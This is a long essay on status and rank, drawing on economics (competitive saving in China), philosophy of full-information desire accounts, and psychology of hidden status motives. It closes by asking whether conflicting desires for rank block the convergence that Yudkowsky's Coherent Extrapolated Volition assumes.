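China is a large real-world example of competition for spouses. About 106 boys were born there for every 100 girls in 1980, close to the natural ratio. By 2005 there were more than 120, mainly because some parents aborted female fetuses. That year, men aged 25 or younger outnumbered women of those ages by about 30 million. Over roughly the same period, household saving rose from 16 percent of disposable income in 1990 to 30 percent in 2007. Wei and Zhang (2011), in *The Competitive Saving Motive*, suggest that as brides became scarcer, parents with sons saved more to help them compete for wives.

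Families with sons save more than families with daughters, but they might do so for many reasons. Wei and Zhang therefore compared similar families with sons across 122 rural counties and 70 cities, and found that they saved more where the surplus of young men was larger. Families with daughters did not save less in those places, although they could have relied on richer sons-in-law. Wei and Zhang suggest that these parents wanted their daughters to have some bargaining power in marriage. Some may also have had to save more for housing because parents of sons had bid up its price.

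Provinces showed the same pattern over time, even after Wei and Zhang controlled for income, the age of the population, the social safety net, and fixed differences between provinces and years. To test whether the surplus of men was the cause, they used the fines that provincial governments had set, more than a decade earlier, for having more children than the rules allowed. These fines affected the ratio of boys to girls at birth, but presumably had little direct effect on family saving years later. This method gave a larger estimate of the effect. Wei and Zhang conclude that the surplus of men can account for about half of the rise in household saving. That figure may be wrong if provinces that set high fines also differed in other ways that affected saving.

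Survey evidence supports this explanation. Among families with one child, 29.8 percent of those with a son named the child's wedding as one of their two main reasons for saving, compared with 18.3 percent of those with a daughter. In 26 villages in Guizhou Province, grooms' families saved as much as half of their income in the year before the wedding and much less afterward. The village sample was too small for formal tests, and a family that has just paid for a wedding might save less anyway. But the pattern is what one would expect if parents wanted wealth for the marriage rather than to be richer than their neighbors. Parents who wanted to be richer than their neighbors for its own sake would also have no particular reason to save more where brides were scarcer.

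By saving more than others, parents could improve their own son's chances of marrying, but not the chances of sons in general, because parents' savings don't change the number of men left without wives.

### Can growth end the competition?

If wealth and education are useful mainly because of how they compare with other people's, making everyone richer and better educated would do little for those with less. The philosophers Brighouse and Swift argue that the value of education, health and wealth does depend partly on this comparison. A master's degree is worth less in a job interview if another candidate has a doctorate, and a healthier rival can work longer hours. Poorer people may also lose self-respect or be unable to join activities that others can afford. Brighouse and Swift conclude that even someone who cares only about how well the worse-off do has a reason to "level down", or reduce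 what the better-off have. They say this has nothing to do with envy and accept that other considerations might outweigh it.

*Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) replies that growth can make these goods more useful to people with less of them, even if the ranking stays the same. In Freiman's example, Donna, who has a doctorate, beats Mary, who has a master's degree, to a position at a research institute. Donna cures cancer there, gets new funding and a promotion, and hires Mary for a better job than the one Mary lost. Freiman admits that the story is stylized, but it shows that more education for Donna could improve Mary's job prospects even though Mary remains less educated.

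Freiman then argues that growth is likely to help more than leveling down in practice. He uses an estimate that each additional year of schooling adds 0.58 percentage points to economic growth. If a country cut schooling by an average of one year and its growth fell from 3 to 2.42 percent, a worker who starts on $20,000 would lose nearly $400,000 over a 50-year career, assuming her pay grows as fast as the economy. Freiman describes this practical case as merely suggestive. He claims that growth can also help with health, but he argues in detail only about education and wealth.

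Freiman points out that a richer society can support more kinds of clubs, music and online communities, giving people more places to belong and more ways to stand out.

Freiman compares jobs to apples. On any one day there is a fixed number of apples, and a rich buyer can outbid a poor one, but we can grow more apples. This is a good answer for things whose supply can grow, including good jobs. It doesn't apply to Ines's case, because nobody can create another seaside plot just like the first. Freiman himself accepts that political power and gold medals are positional.

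Even when they discuss jobs, Freiman and his opponents are mostly asking what a society should do over decades, but Mary has to find work now. If she knew everything about the labor market, including how much people like Donna would do for it in twenty years, she would still have a reason to want the better degree for this year's interview. Growth would make losing less bad for her, and if there were enough good jobs, she might not need to compete at all.

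### When material goods are abundant

Whether abundance would reduce competition for what remains scarce depends partly on how quickly people tire of having more. Cole and colleagues show this for families that grow richer from one generation to the next. If extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, saving to get a better match eventually becomes negligible, because the match matters less and less compared with everything else. If extra consumption loses its value quickly, the effect of competition on saving grows over time, because a family that already has nearly everything money can buy gives up little by saving more to compete.

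In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" in which safe superintelligence has made human labor unnecessary for any practical purpose and people can change human nature as they like. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom thinks people could still spend their time on art, rituals, sports and games, among other things. The reviewer doubts that sports would survive, because if people had robot bodies, the richest person would buy the best body and win. A player who only wanted to win would then have a reason to be richer than the other players, even if everyone had unlimited food and housing.

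However, the example depends on what the rules allow. Players could agree to use identical bodies. The reviewer wonders about zones where everyone has a randomly selected biological body, but he also thinks it would be hard to say what counts as an unfair advantage once people can change everything about themselves.

### Changing who gets what

If relative wealth gets a person what she wants, reflection can't remove her reason to want it, but a different way of allocating the scarce good could. If the town gave the seaside plot to one of the three by an equal lottery and barred the winner from selling it, Ines would gain nothing by being richer than Omar. Without the ban, the richest of them could buy the plot afterward. The lottery might give the plot to whoever cared least about swimming. If the town made it a public beach instead, all three could swim there, though none of them could live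 there.

Some changes would only move the competition elsewhere. If the town gave the plot to the best swimmer, Ines would stop working overtime and start training. Freiman similarly argues that if everyone had the same qualifications, employers would still need to choose among applicants, who would try to stand out through chess, theater or athletics instead.

Making wealth more equal might not reduce competition, either. When families have similar wealth, saving a little more moves a family past many others, so Postlewaite expects them to compete harder. He adds in a later paper that this depends on the details. In a different model by Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko, greater inequality may lead people to spend more to keep their rank.

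In another stable outcome of Cole and colleagues' model, there is no race for wealth. Men inherit their rank from their fathers, and the highest-ranked man marries the most sought-after woman, however rich or poor he is. If a couple breaks this rule, their son falls to the bottom rank, so a woman who would like to marry a richer man of lower rank has a reason to refuse him. People have the same desires as before, but they no longer save to help their sons marry well. The arrangement holds only under certain conditions. For example, fortunes at the bottom must be far enough apart that a low-ranked man can't easily save enough to tempt a woman above his rank. Few people would choose this arrangement, since it replaces competition with privilege by birth.

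Spouses can't be allocated by lottery, but governments can affect how scarce they are. Wei and Zhang suggest that improving women's economic status would weaken the preference for sons, and that relaxing China's limits on family size would help balance the sex ratio. *Positional Goods and Upstream Agency* draws attention to the people who supply scarce goods or give them their value, especially in higher education. A university could give applicants less reason to outdo one another by creating more places or drawing lots among all who qualify.

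## Would full information and clear thinking remove a desire for rank?

Drawing lots for scarce places would not satisfy a person who wants to come first for its own sake. Suppose Marta, a soil chemist, wants to be the most cited scientist in her field. She has 9,000 citations, and her colleague Paul, who is first, has 11,000. She knows that passing him won't bring her a grant, a job or a prize, but she wants to do it for its own sake, as the experiments on status suggest some people might. If the owners of the citation database found that 3,000 of Paul's citations belonged to another man with the same name, Marta would get her wish, although nobody would have read any more of her work.

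### What facts can weaken

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing whether a desire like Marta's is rational through "cognitive psychotherapy", which doesn't require a therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. By Brandt's definition, which Velleman quotes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), these are facts that the science of her day accepts or that public evidence supports, together with logic. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that nobody may reward or punish the person, use evaluative language, relax her artificially, or influence her by their prestige. So a famous chemist may not try to change Marta's desire by telling her that counting citations is vulgar. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational if it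 would not.

Even a final desire may owe some of its strength to mistakes, and Brandt described four kinds. Some desires depend on false beliefs. Marta may think that the chemists she admires follow the rankings, when none of them could say who is first. Others come from the surrounding culture rather than from experience. Marta's teachers may have spoken of the most cited chemists with awe, but she does not know what it is like to be one. People also generalize from untypical examples. Marta may have known one top chemist who was very happy but would have been just as happy in ninetieth place. Finally, early deprivation can exaggerate a desire. If Marta was the youngest of five and her parents noticed her only when she came top of the class, she may still be trying to get their attention.

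Thinking hard about all this might weaken Marta's wish a good deal. But Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of reflection removes them, and he counted those as rational too. Sennett objects that on this view an alcoholic who goes on drinking after losing his job, family and friends could have a rational desire to drink. He suggests three classes instead: desires that facts weaken, desires that facts create or strengthen, and "non-rational" desires that facts don't affect. Whatever is left of Marta's wish seems to belong in the third class.

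Adrian Piper makes a similar complaint in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. She thinks Brandt's procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational ones. If she is right, Marta could use the procedure to learn that her wish isn't just left over from an unhappy childhood, but she couldn't use it to learn whether being first is worth wanting.

### The poor man's son

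Marta may also be wrong about how satisfying coming first would be. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith tells of a poor man's son who admires the rich and imagines how content he would be with a palace, a carriage and many servants. He works at a hard profession all his life and flatters people he hates to get them, and in the first month alone he suffers more trouble than he ever would have without them. When he is old and ill, he finds that wealth and greatness are trinkets that bring neither ease nor peace of mind.

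Smith thinks the old man has seen the truth, but he notes that people mostly think this way when they are sick or in low spirits. Once they feel better, they admire palaces again. He is glad they do, because the illusion leads them to farm the land, found cities and improve the sciences. The rich, who can't eat much more than anyone else, end up sharing much of what they have with the people who work for them. In another chapter of the same book, he calls admiration of the rich necessary for keeping up the order of society but also the most universal cause of the corruption of people's moral sentiments, because people give wealth the respect that only wisdom and virtue deserve.

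If Marta works on Sundays because she wrongly expects first place to make her happy, farmers may benefit from her mistake, but she would stop making it if she knew everything. Smith's story doesn't show that everyone who rises in rank is disappointed, though. The business students in Anderson and colleagues' review became happier when their standing rose. A desire also doesn't always involve a prediction about how it will feel to satisfy it. A man can want his family to bury him in his home village even though he knows he won't feel anything. If Marta wants first place in this way, learning that it would hardly cheer her up needn't change her mind.

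### Asking a better-informed self

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an adviser instead of a course of reflection. The adviser is the person herself, but with complete and vivid knowledge of herself and her circumstances, and she makes no mistakes in reasoning about means. She says what she would want her ordinary self to want if she were in that self's place. In Railton's example, a traveler called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. His fully informed self, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

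Marta-Plus wouldn't have to care about citations herself. As Railton points out, an adviser who already knows everything doesn't want more information, but may still want her ignorant self to want it. Marta-Plus would look at Marta's prospects. If Paul is about to publish three famous papers and Marta will never catch up, Marta-Plus would probably want her to want something else, provided Marta could change. If Marta will instead pass Paul in four years and enjoy it, and would lose interest in her work without this ambition, Marta-Plus might want her to keep it.

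In the second case, Marta-Plus may approve of the wish only because it keeps Marta working. For Railton, something is intrinsically good for a person only if it is in her interest apart from any of her other interests. So first place would be intrinsically good for Marta only if Marta-Plus wanted her to seek it for no further reason. Railton allows for this, saying that some people may be made so that rather unappealing things are essential to their flourishing, and that we can call an end morally bad without denying that it is good for the person who has it.

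Whether idealized reflection can remove a final desire depends partly on what the theorist allows to change. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, note that some theorists require a person's idealized preferences to agree with her actual fundamental values, while others let those values change. If wanting to be first is one of her fundamental values, that desire survives by definition under the stricter rule but may disappear under the looser one.

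### Wanting to want it

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that desire, and in particular from wanting it to be the desire one acts on. He described two addicts who crave the same drug. One hates his craving and fights it, while the other is glad of his and would try to get it back if it faded. Marta could resemble either addict. She may despise herself for looking up Paul's citations at midnight, or she may think she would hardly be herself without the ambition.

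Finding out which Marta is like shows whether she endorses the desire, but doesn't remove it. Her attitude may also rest on a mistake. She could be ashamed of her ambition only because she wrongly thinks it makes her research worse. Railton's approach would correct this, because it relies on what she would want to want if she were fully informed.

But Marta's ideal may be to become a chemist who never counts her citations, even if most of her current motives conflict with it. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that full-information accounts deal badly with such ideals because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that we can treat a person's ideals as part of her motives. That seems right, but Marta would still have to decide how much her ideal matters compared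 with her wish to surpass Paul.

### Fitting the desire to principles

Reflective equilibrium is a method for making judgments consistent. Marta can use it to test her judgment that being first is worth wanting, but not the desire itself, because a desire isn't a judgment. Suppose she also believes that credit should go to good work and that Paul's career matters as much as hers. She notices that she was pleased when a journal unfairly rejected his last paper and that she has been pressing her students to cite her, both of which conflict with her principles.

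She can resolve this without giving up her wish to be first. She could want to be first only through work that deserves it, with other chemists getting a fair reading. She could also accept that Paul has as much right as she does to want first place. People can want something for themselves without thinking that everyone else should want them to have it. A mother can hope that her daughter gets the lead in the school play without expecting the other mothers to hope so too.

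Reflective equilibrium would therefore probably remove Marta's spite and her temptation to cheat, but leave her wish to win fairly. A colleague who started from the principle that scientists should care only about the truth might reject that wish too, without having reasoned any better than Marta. Even if Marta adopted that principle, she might still want to be first, much as a smoker can want a cigarette while judging that he shouldn't have one.

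Philosophers disagree about whether we can criticize a final desire on a firmer basis. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) rejects the answer he gave in an earlier book and thinks that considering what it is to be an agent would lead to a more promising one.

### Does it matter where the desire came from?

Someone might think the desire's history is enough to dismiss it. On the evolutionary account, people want rank because it brought their ancestors food and mates. Marta has plenty to eat, and more citations won't bring her more children, so perhaps she has no more reason to pursue rank than to keep insuring a house she has sold. The same argument would apply if she had learned to want first place as a way of getting her parents' attention.

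But love and curiosity probably have a similar history. Parents who loved their children raised more of them, and people who were curious about their surroundings found more food. A couple who adopt a baby don't pass on their genes by loving her, but nobody concludes that they should love her less. An astronomer doesn't have to give up her curiosity about distant galaxies just because it won't help her find food. If the argument from origins removed Marta's desire for rank, it would remove these as well. Similarly, as Railton continues the story, Lonnie keeps feeling better after clear drinks and comes to want them for their own sake. He doesn't need to stop liking them once he is well.

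Someone who accepts this could still say that love and curiosity are worth having, whatever their origins, and that the wish to be first isn't. Or she could point out that Marta can have her wish only if Paul loses his place. These may be good reasons to give up the desire, but they depend on what the desire is for and how it affects other people, not on where it came from.

The comparison with insurance fails. People insure a house only to protect themselves against losing it, so they have no reason to keep paying once they sell it. By assumption, Marta doesn't want to be first for the sake of anything else, so her desire can't become pointless in that way.

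A desire's history matters more when a belief supports the desire. If Marta thinks Paul is a plagiarist only because a student told her so, she loses her evidence when she learns that the student was speaking out of jealousy. She may also believe that being first is important in itself, whatever anyone wants. If natural selection would have led people to believe this whether or not it was true, she should be less confident of it. But the same reasoning applies to the belief that loving one's children is important in itself.

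Marta wants to be first partly because of beliefs that could be false, such as that other chemists are watching the rankings, that the pleasure would last, or that citations measure how good a chemist is. Correcting a belief may only change what she wants to be first in. If she learns that chemists often cite reviews and descriptions of methods for convenience, she may stop caring about citations and want to be the best soil chemist instead, which is still a desire for rank. If she simply wants to be ahead of Paul and expects nothing from it, her desire doesn't depend on any belief that new facts could correct.

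### Would there be one verdict?

New knowledge can change a desire without correcting a mistake, as when someone tries a new food and finds that she likes it. Marta has never been first, and she has never lived in a way that made rankings irrelevant to her, but Marta-Plus is supposed to know what both are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that defining a person's good by what she would want with full information is unworkable. *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, outlines his reasoning.

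One step in the argument is that people can learn some things about a life only by living it. Suppose Marta-Plus lives one life as the most cited soil chemist and another as a village schoolteacher who left research at 35. If she remembers the first life during the second, she won't experience teaching as the schoolteacher does, because the schoolteacher has never heard a hall full of chemists applaud her. If she forgets each life before she starts the next, she may think rank matters enormously at the end of one and not at all at the end of the other. Someone would then have to weigh these judgments against each other, which seems hard to do without already having a view about how much rank matters.

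*Against utilitarianism* also describes some replies. Stephen Campbell would have the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking, as people do in ordinary life. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of a life to assess it. These replies work well for easy comparisons. If Marta would lose her health and all her friends by coming first, Marta-Plus doesn't need to live through that life to advise against it. The replies help less when the two lives differ mainly in whether Marta is first.

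In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out Rosati's own objection that the adviser may care about things the actual person doesn't. To know what Paul would lose if Marta passed him, Marta-Plus might have to sympathize with him, and she might then want Marta to leave him in first place. If Marta has no such sympathy, she may not see why Marta-Plus's wish should matter to her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary version of herself, obsessed with chocolate, wants her to order a chocolate pie.

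Rosati also objects that the adviser may be impossible. To appreciate very different lives fully, the adviser would have to be able to take on very different characters, and she might then have no character of her own from which to prefer one life to another. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a person is hard to imagine, but not that one couldn't exist.

Another difficulty seems especially serious for citations. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's claim that people's values are shaped partly by limitations that an ideal adviser lacks. Marta pays attention to citation counts partly because nobody can read and judge everything that soil chemists publish. Someone who could do so might have little interest in the ranking. It would be hard to say whether that person had realized the ranking wasn't worth caring about or had only lost the point of view from which it matters. Loeb (1995) argues that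 no single theory can do justice both to the idea that a person's good must be able to motivate her and to the idea that she should judge it from a position of knowledge.

Railton anticipated part of the problem. He allowed that several sets of wants might appeal equally to the adviser, in which case more than one life could be best for the same person. He also suggested working out what the adviser would want by imagining many small changes in belief, since we can often predict the effect of each. He admitted that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the final result, which he called a big "if". The order might well matter for Marta. If she first learned how much Paul's place means to him, she might never enjoy passing him, but if she first learned how much she would enjoy passing him, his disappointment might not trouble her much.

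Whatever order Marta learned things in, she would lose her false beliefs and find out that the chemists she admires don't know who is first. But there may be no fact about whether she would still want to be first once she was fully informed.

Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts in which the person knows everything about her options, and that Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. Marta could partly meet that standard by talking to retired chemists who were once the most cited in their fields, and to others who stopped competing in their thirties. She might still want to pass Paul, and she might feel differently about it at 60 than at 40.

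## Do people disown status motives once they notice them?

Talking to retired chemists will help Marta only if they know what drove them and are willing to tell her. One who held first place for ten years may say he never looked at the rankings. He may be telling the truth, he may be lying, or he may have wanted first place without realizing it.

### Motives that people hide from themselves

Simler and Hanson (2018), in *The Elephant in the Brain*, argue that people often fail to notice their own status motives. The "elephant" is the selfish side of the mind, which people don't like to mention. Quillette's 2018 review of the book describes an evolved "introspective blind spot" that hides people's deeper motives from them.

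On this view, a wish for standing drives much of what people give, study, say and buy. A donor thinks she gives to help sick children, but she also wants to be seen as generous. A student thinks she is at university to learn, but she mainly wants a degree that will set her above others. A man talking about wine at dinner thinks he is sharing what he knows, but he is showing off his knowledge. The reasons these people would give can be true without explaining all of their behavior. If the student only wanted to learn, she wouldn't be pleased when a lecture she has paid for is canceled, and if the dinner guests only wanted information, they would be keener to listen than to talk.

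Hiding a status motive helps because people think less of someone who acts for show. Hiding it from oneself may help even more. A donor to a children's charity who knows she is showing off has to keep up a lie, and a friend may see through it. She avoids this problem if she believes she cares only about the children. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Elephant in the Brain* quotes a description of self-deception as "a ploy our brains use to look good while behaving badly", and notes that Simler and Hanson don't claim to have originated the idea.

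### An evolved function is not a motive

One objection is that the function of a trait, meaning the effect for which natural selection favored it, need not be anything the person wants. People probably like sweet things because sugar gave their ancestors energy, but a man who drinks diet soda doesn't secretly want calories, or he would choose the ordinary kind. Similarly, generosity may have spread because it brought people allies and standing, but a woman who gives to a hospital may still want only to help the patients.

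The soda example suggests finding out what someone wants by separating their possible aims and seeing which one they follow. For the donor, this means comparing what she gives when others can see with what she gives when they can't. Players in the laboratory games described earlier gave more when others could see, which is better evidence of a status motive than any story about evolution. But it doesn't show that status motivates the whole gift. If a donor gives $100 in public and $80 in secret, the audience explains only $20 of the public gift.

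Some of the behavior may also have nothing to do with wanting status. The student may want a better degree than other applicants only to get a job, just as Ines wants to be richer than Omar only to get the seaside plot, and would probably say so if asked. People who care about the impression they make don't always want to rank high, either. Sezer (2017), reviewing research on how people present themselves, distinguishes the desire to be liked from the desire to seem competent and be respected. The man talking about wine may only hope the other guests will like him.

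A further objection is that a donor's own words can't count against the claim. If she admits that she gives for status, she seems to confirm it, and if she denies it, someone who believes in hidden motives can say that the motive is hidden from her. The claim therefore has to rest on other evidence, such as what she does when nobody is watching.

### What drivers say about their cars

*Honestly, why are you driving a BMW?* (Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2006) surveyed car owners and found that they said status mattered less to them than to others. This suggests self-deception or dishonesty but doesn't establish either.

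Suppose nine of ten drivers care about status at a level of 2 out of 10, and one cares at a level of 9. Each of the nine cares less than the average of the other drivers, which is about 2.8, so all nine could truthfully say that status matters less to them than to others. But if all ten described themselves and the others correctly, their average rating of themselves would equal their average rating of others. If the average self-rating is lower, some drivers must be understating their own concern with status or overstating other people's.

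People can easily overstate how much others care about status. A woman who chose a BMW after comparing repair costs remembers the comparison, but her neighbor sees only the BMW. She, in turn, has to guess at his reasons, while she knows many of her own. But she may have compared repair costs only among cars she wouldn't be embarrassed to park outside her office, and forgotten that she never considered the others. The survey can't show whether people are overstating others' concern with status or overlooking their own.

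### Why it pays to look uninterested in status

*The Denigration of Heroes* (Hahl and Zuckerman, 2014) reports three experiments on how observers judge people who gain status. The participants were Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. In one experiment, 139 people read about two players who judged whether pictures contained more black or white squares. One player got all five pictures right and the other got two. Using a sham test of taste in paintings, the experimenters had told participants that they shared the winner's personality type. The participants then rated typical members of the winner's and the loser's types.

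Some participants read that the results would stay private, and others read that at least 30 of the players' peers would see them. Some also read that each correct answer earned $10 for charity. The table shows how the winner's type compared with the loser's.

| Results | $10 for charity per correct answer | Status | Considerateness | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | Higher | Lower | Lower |
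| Public | Yes | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Private | No | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Private | Yes | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The winner played equally well in every version. When others would see the results, participants rated the winner's type as less authentic than the loser's, even if the winner was also earning money for charity. Sour grapes can't explain these ratings, since all the participants thought they were of the winner's type. In the public version with charity, the more a participant thought publicity had motivated the winner, the less authentic she rated the winner's type compared with the loser's. Participants also tended to credit the winner with either a wish for publicity or a wish to help the charity, although someone can have both.

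In another of the experiments, two players solved the problems together. One repeatedly gave way to the other, who was encouraging and kind about it. The players' words were the same in both versions participants read, but when the players knew of a bonus for teamwork, participants rated the kind player's type as less authentic than the other's. When the players didn't know about it, participants saw no clear difference.

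Each group had only 21 to 37 people, and they were judging fictional strangers. But the results fit familiar behavior. Hahl and Zuckerman mention that a baseball player who hits a home run is supposed to trot quickly around the bases with his head down, so that he doesn't seem to gloat over the pitcher.

These experiments show that people have a reason to deny wanting status, but not that they do, because nobody in them denied it. Winners kept their higher status even when participants distrusted them, so a visible wish for status may reduce trust in a winner more than it lowers the winner's rank. The bonus experiment also suggests that kind words don't help much when everyone can see what the speaker stands to gain. If so, a person who sincerely believes in her own good motives may have an advantage over one who only claims to have them. Simler and Hanson's argument depends on such an advantage.

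### What might happen when someone notices

Helen gives $500 a year to a children's hospital, which prints its donors' names in a newsletter. One year the hospital leaves her out by mistake, and she is angry for a week. She realizes she cares about being listed much more than she thought.

Suppose a hospital newsletter leaves a donor's name off its list of donors, and she notices that she wants to be on the list for the status. Her desire may fade once she notices it. She may instead keep it and hide it better, telling her friends that she never reads the newsletter while making sure the hospital corrects the mistake. Or she may start to seek status through anonymity, asking the hospital never to print her name again and looking down on donors who let it print theirs. She may also accept the desire, tell her friends that she likes seeing her name there, and go on giving.

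| What happens to the desire | What Helen says | When she gives more |
|---|---|---|
| It fades | She doesn't care about the list | Never; she gives the same whoever knows |
| She hides it better | She doesn't care about the list | When the newsletter will print her name |
| It moves to modesty | She doesn't care about the list | When people will hear that she refused to be listed |
| She accepts it | She likes being on the list | When the newsletter will print her name |

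She says the same thing in three of the four cases, so her friends could tell those three apart only by watching what she gives.

There is little evidence that noticing a status motive makes it fade. Marta's case showed that a desire can weaken when a person learns that it rests on a false belief. But Helen has only learned something about herself, not that she was wrong about the hospital or its newsletter, and what she learned may or may not bother her.

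There is more reason to expect her to hide the desire, because Hahl and Zuckerman's participants distrusted people who stood to gain from being seen to do well. The car owners' answers would also fit people hiding a concern with status, but the survey doesn't show that any of them had noticed that concern in themselves.

Some people admit to wanting status. Many of the students who played cards for applause did, and most of the office workers surveyed about job titles said they would choose a better one over a raise. These answers suggest that some people can see such motives in themselves, at least when the stakes are low and the person asking is a stranger. The office workers might not have said the same to their colleagues.

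According to Shortform's summary of *The Elephant in the Brain*, Simler and Hanson think that people who learn to recognize their hidden motives can become less selfish or turn their self-interest toward better ends. Helen, for example, could ask the hospital to list donors by the number of hours they volunteer, and then try to come first. In Hahl and Zuckerman's experiment, when the winner's correct answers publicly earned money for charity, participants thought the winner's type more considerate than the loser's but less authentic. Helen's friends might likewise think her kind but not quite trust her.

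### Yoga, meditation and pride in goodness

*Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (Gebauer et al., 2018) tests whether yoga and meditation quiet the ego. Many people expect them to, because yoga philosophy and Buddhism treat the self, with its natural wish for exaltation, as the chief source of unhappiness. People who practice yoga or meditation might therefore seem the most likely to lose a desire for rank. Gebauer and colleagues test this expectation against the self-centrality principle, which holds that practicing any skill makes it more important to a person's view of herself, and that people tend to have an inflated opinion of themselves in whatever is important to them. If the principle is right, a person who practices yoga should come to think more highly of herself as a yoga student.

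In their first experiment, Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and questioned them repeatedly, sometimes after yoga and sometimes when they had not been practicing, to compare each student's answers in the two conditions. The online supplement, *Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement*, gives the questions and results. Students compared their yoga skills with those of the average member of their class. They also rated their agreement with statements such as "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding", which measure communal narcissism, an inflated view of one's own goodness. Other statements, such as "I like having authority over people", measured agentic narcissism, which concerns power and ability. The table shows how much higher students scored after yoga, in standard deviations.

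| Measure | Difference after yoga | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating oneself above average at yoga | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.26 |
| Communal narcissism | 0.21 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Self-esteem | 0.29 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Agentic narcissism (allowing for communal) | 0.01 | −0.06 to 0.09 |

Students rated themselves above the class average even when they hadn't been practicing, and yoga widened the gap. The effect on the three measures that rose was no smaller in students who had practiced for more years, so it wasn't just beginners' enthusiasm.

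A second experiment followed 162 meditators for four weeks and also found more self-enhancement, meaning an inflated view of oneself, after meditation. But two additional measures, which compared people's claims with the facts, showed no clear effect. For one, participants said how familiar they were with various things, including "vipannana meditation", which doesn't exist. The other compared how well participants thought they had recognized emotions in pictures with how well they had done. Gebauer and colleagues warn that both measures may be poor. But the remaining evidence consists of people's opinions of themselves, and higher self-esteem isn't always a mistake.

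Vaughan-Johnston, Jacobson and colleagues (2021), in *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, repeated both experiments in Canada with 97 yoga students and 300 university students, and published their plans in advance. Self-enhancement rose again. They did not clearly find that the practices became more important to people's view of themselves, although an analysis combining the old and new data supported all of the original conclusions. Lumma (2019) objects to how Gebauer and colleagues defined and measured a quiet ego, and thinks their conclusions went too far. For example, a quiet ego might mean less preoccupation with oneself, which someone could have along with high self-esteem.

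It is also unclear whether the results hold where yoga and meditation began. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, Gebauer granted that people from places with old Buddhist traditions might practice differently. He thought this unlikely to matter, because other research on self-enhancement in those populations supports the self-centrality principle.

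The yoga students differ from Helen because nobody asked them to examine their motives. The experiments do suggest that a practice meant to humble people can give them a new way to feel superior. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues remark that meditators may take pride in their ability to "sit with" negative thoughts. But the experiments don't show a desire for rank moving from one field to another. If students had turned from wanting power to wanting to be the kindest, agentic narcissism should have fallen as communal narcissism rose, though it stayed the same. Most of the questions were also about what students believed of themselves, and a student can think she is the most caring person she knows without wanting to be.

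### What a public denial is worth

If most thoughtful people say publicly that they don't care about rank, that may be evidence that most people would stop caring about it after idealized reflection. But the evidence is weaker because saying so can raise a person's rank. Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides note that people in experimental groups gain status by displaying altruism or virtue, and indifference to status often passes for a virtue.

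Suppose that half of a group has lost the desire for rank after long reflection and half has kept it. Of those who have lost it, 95 percent say in public that they don't want rank. Of those who have kept it, 80 percent say the same, because it earns them respect. If a member of the group says that she doesn't want rank, the probability that she has lost the desire is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54.

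The probability was 0.50 before she spoke, so we learn almost nothing from her statement. If an anonymous survey lowered the 80 percent to 30 percent, the same statement would raise the probability to 0.76.

An anonymous survey removes the reward for publicly denying a desire for rank, but it doesn't help when a person is deceiving herself. Watching what she does when nobody will know, as with Helen's gifts, is a better test. A person may also say, sincerely and accurately, that she doesn't want to want rank and still want it, just as Frankfurt's addict hates his craving but still has it. If disowning rank earns respect, a whole community may come to condemn the desire for rank because its members are competing for that respect.

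A fully informed adviser like Marta-Plus would know her own motives. If Simler and Hanson are even partly right, she would find more desires for rank in herself than people now report. She might want to be rid of some of them and be happy to keep others. People's current accounts of themselves are a poor guide to which ones she would keep.

Admitting to the desire usually tells us more than denying it. In the example, 20 percent of those who have kept the desire say publicly that they have it, compared with 5 percent of those who have lost it, so someone who admits it has probably kept it. An admission tells us less among people who admire bluntness. On a trading floor like that, a trader may say that he is only there to beat the others because it makes him sound tough, even if he never thinks about them after work.

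## Do conflicting desires for rank stop people's extrapolated values from converging?

Suppose Marta and Paul have both reflected as well as anyone could. They know their own motives and have no false beliefs about citations, and each still wants to be the most cited soil chemist. Neither has made a mistake, so learning more won't resolve their conflict. No one could give them both what they want, because only one of them can be the most cited.

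In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI act on what humanity would want after this kind of reflection, but only where people's wishes agree. Would their wishes agree if nearly everyone wanted to be first?

### Two ways of agreeing

Marta's and Paul's values would converge in form but not in content. Asked what they want, both would answer "that I be first". But "I" refers to Marta when she says it and to Paul when he does, so they want incompatible things.

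Desires of the same form don't always conflict. Two parents may each want "that my child be safe", and both children can be safe. The parents can also share the wish that both children be safe. If Marta generalizes her wish to be first in the same way, she gets the wish that everybody be first, which is impossible. She and Paul could share the wish that everybody have a fair chance of being first, but that wish would be fulfilled even if Paul won.

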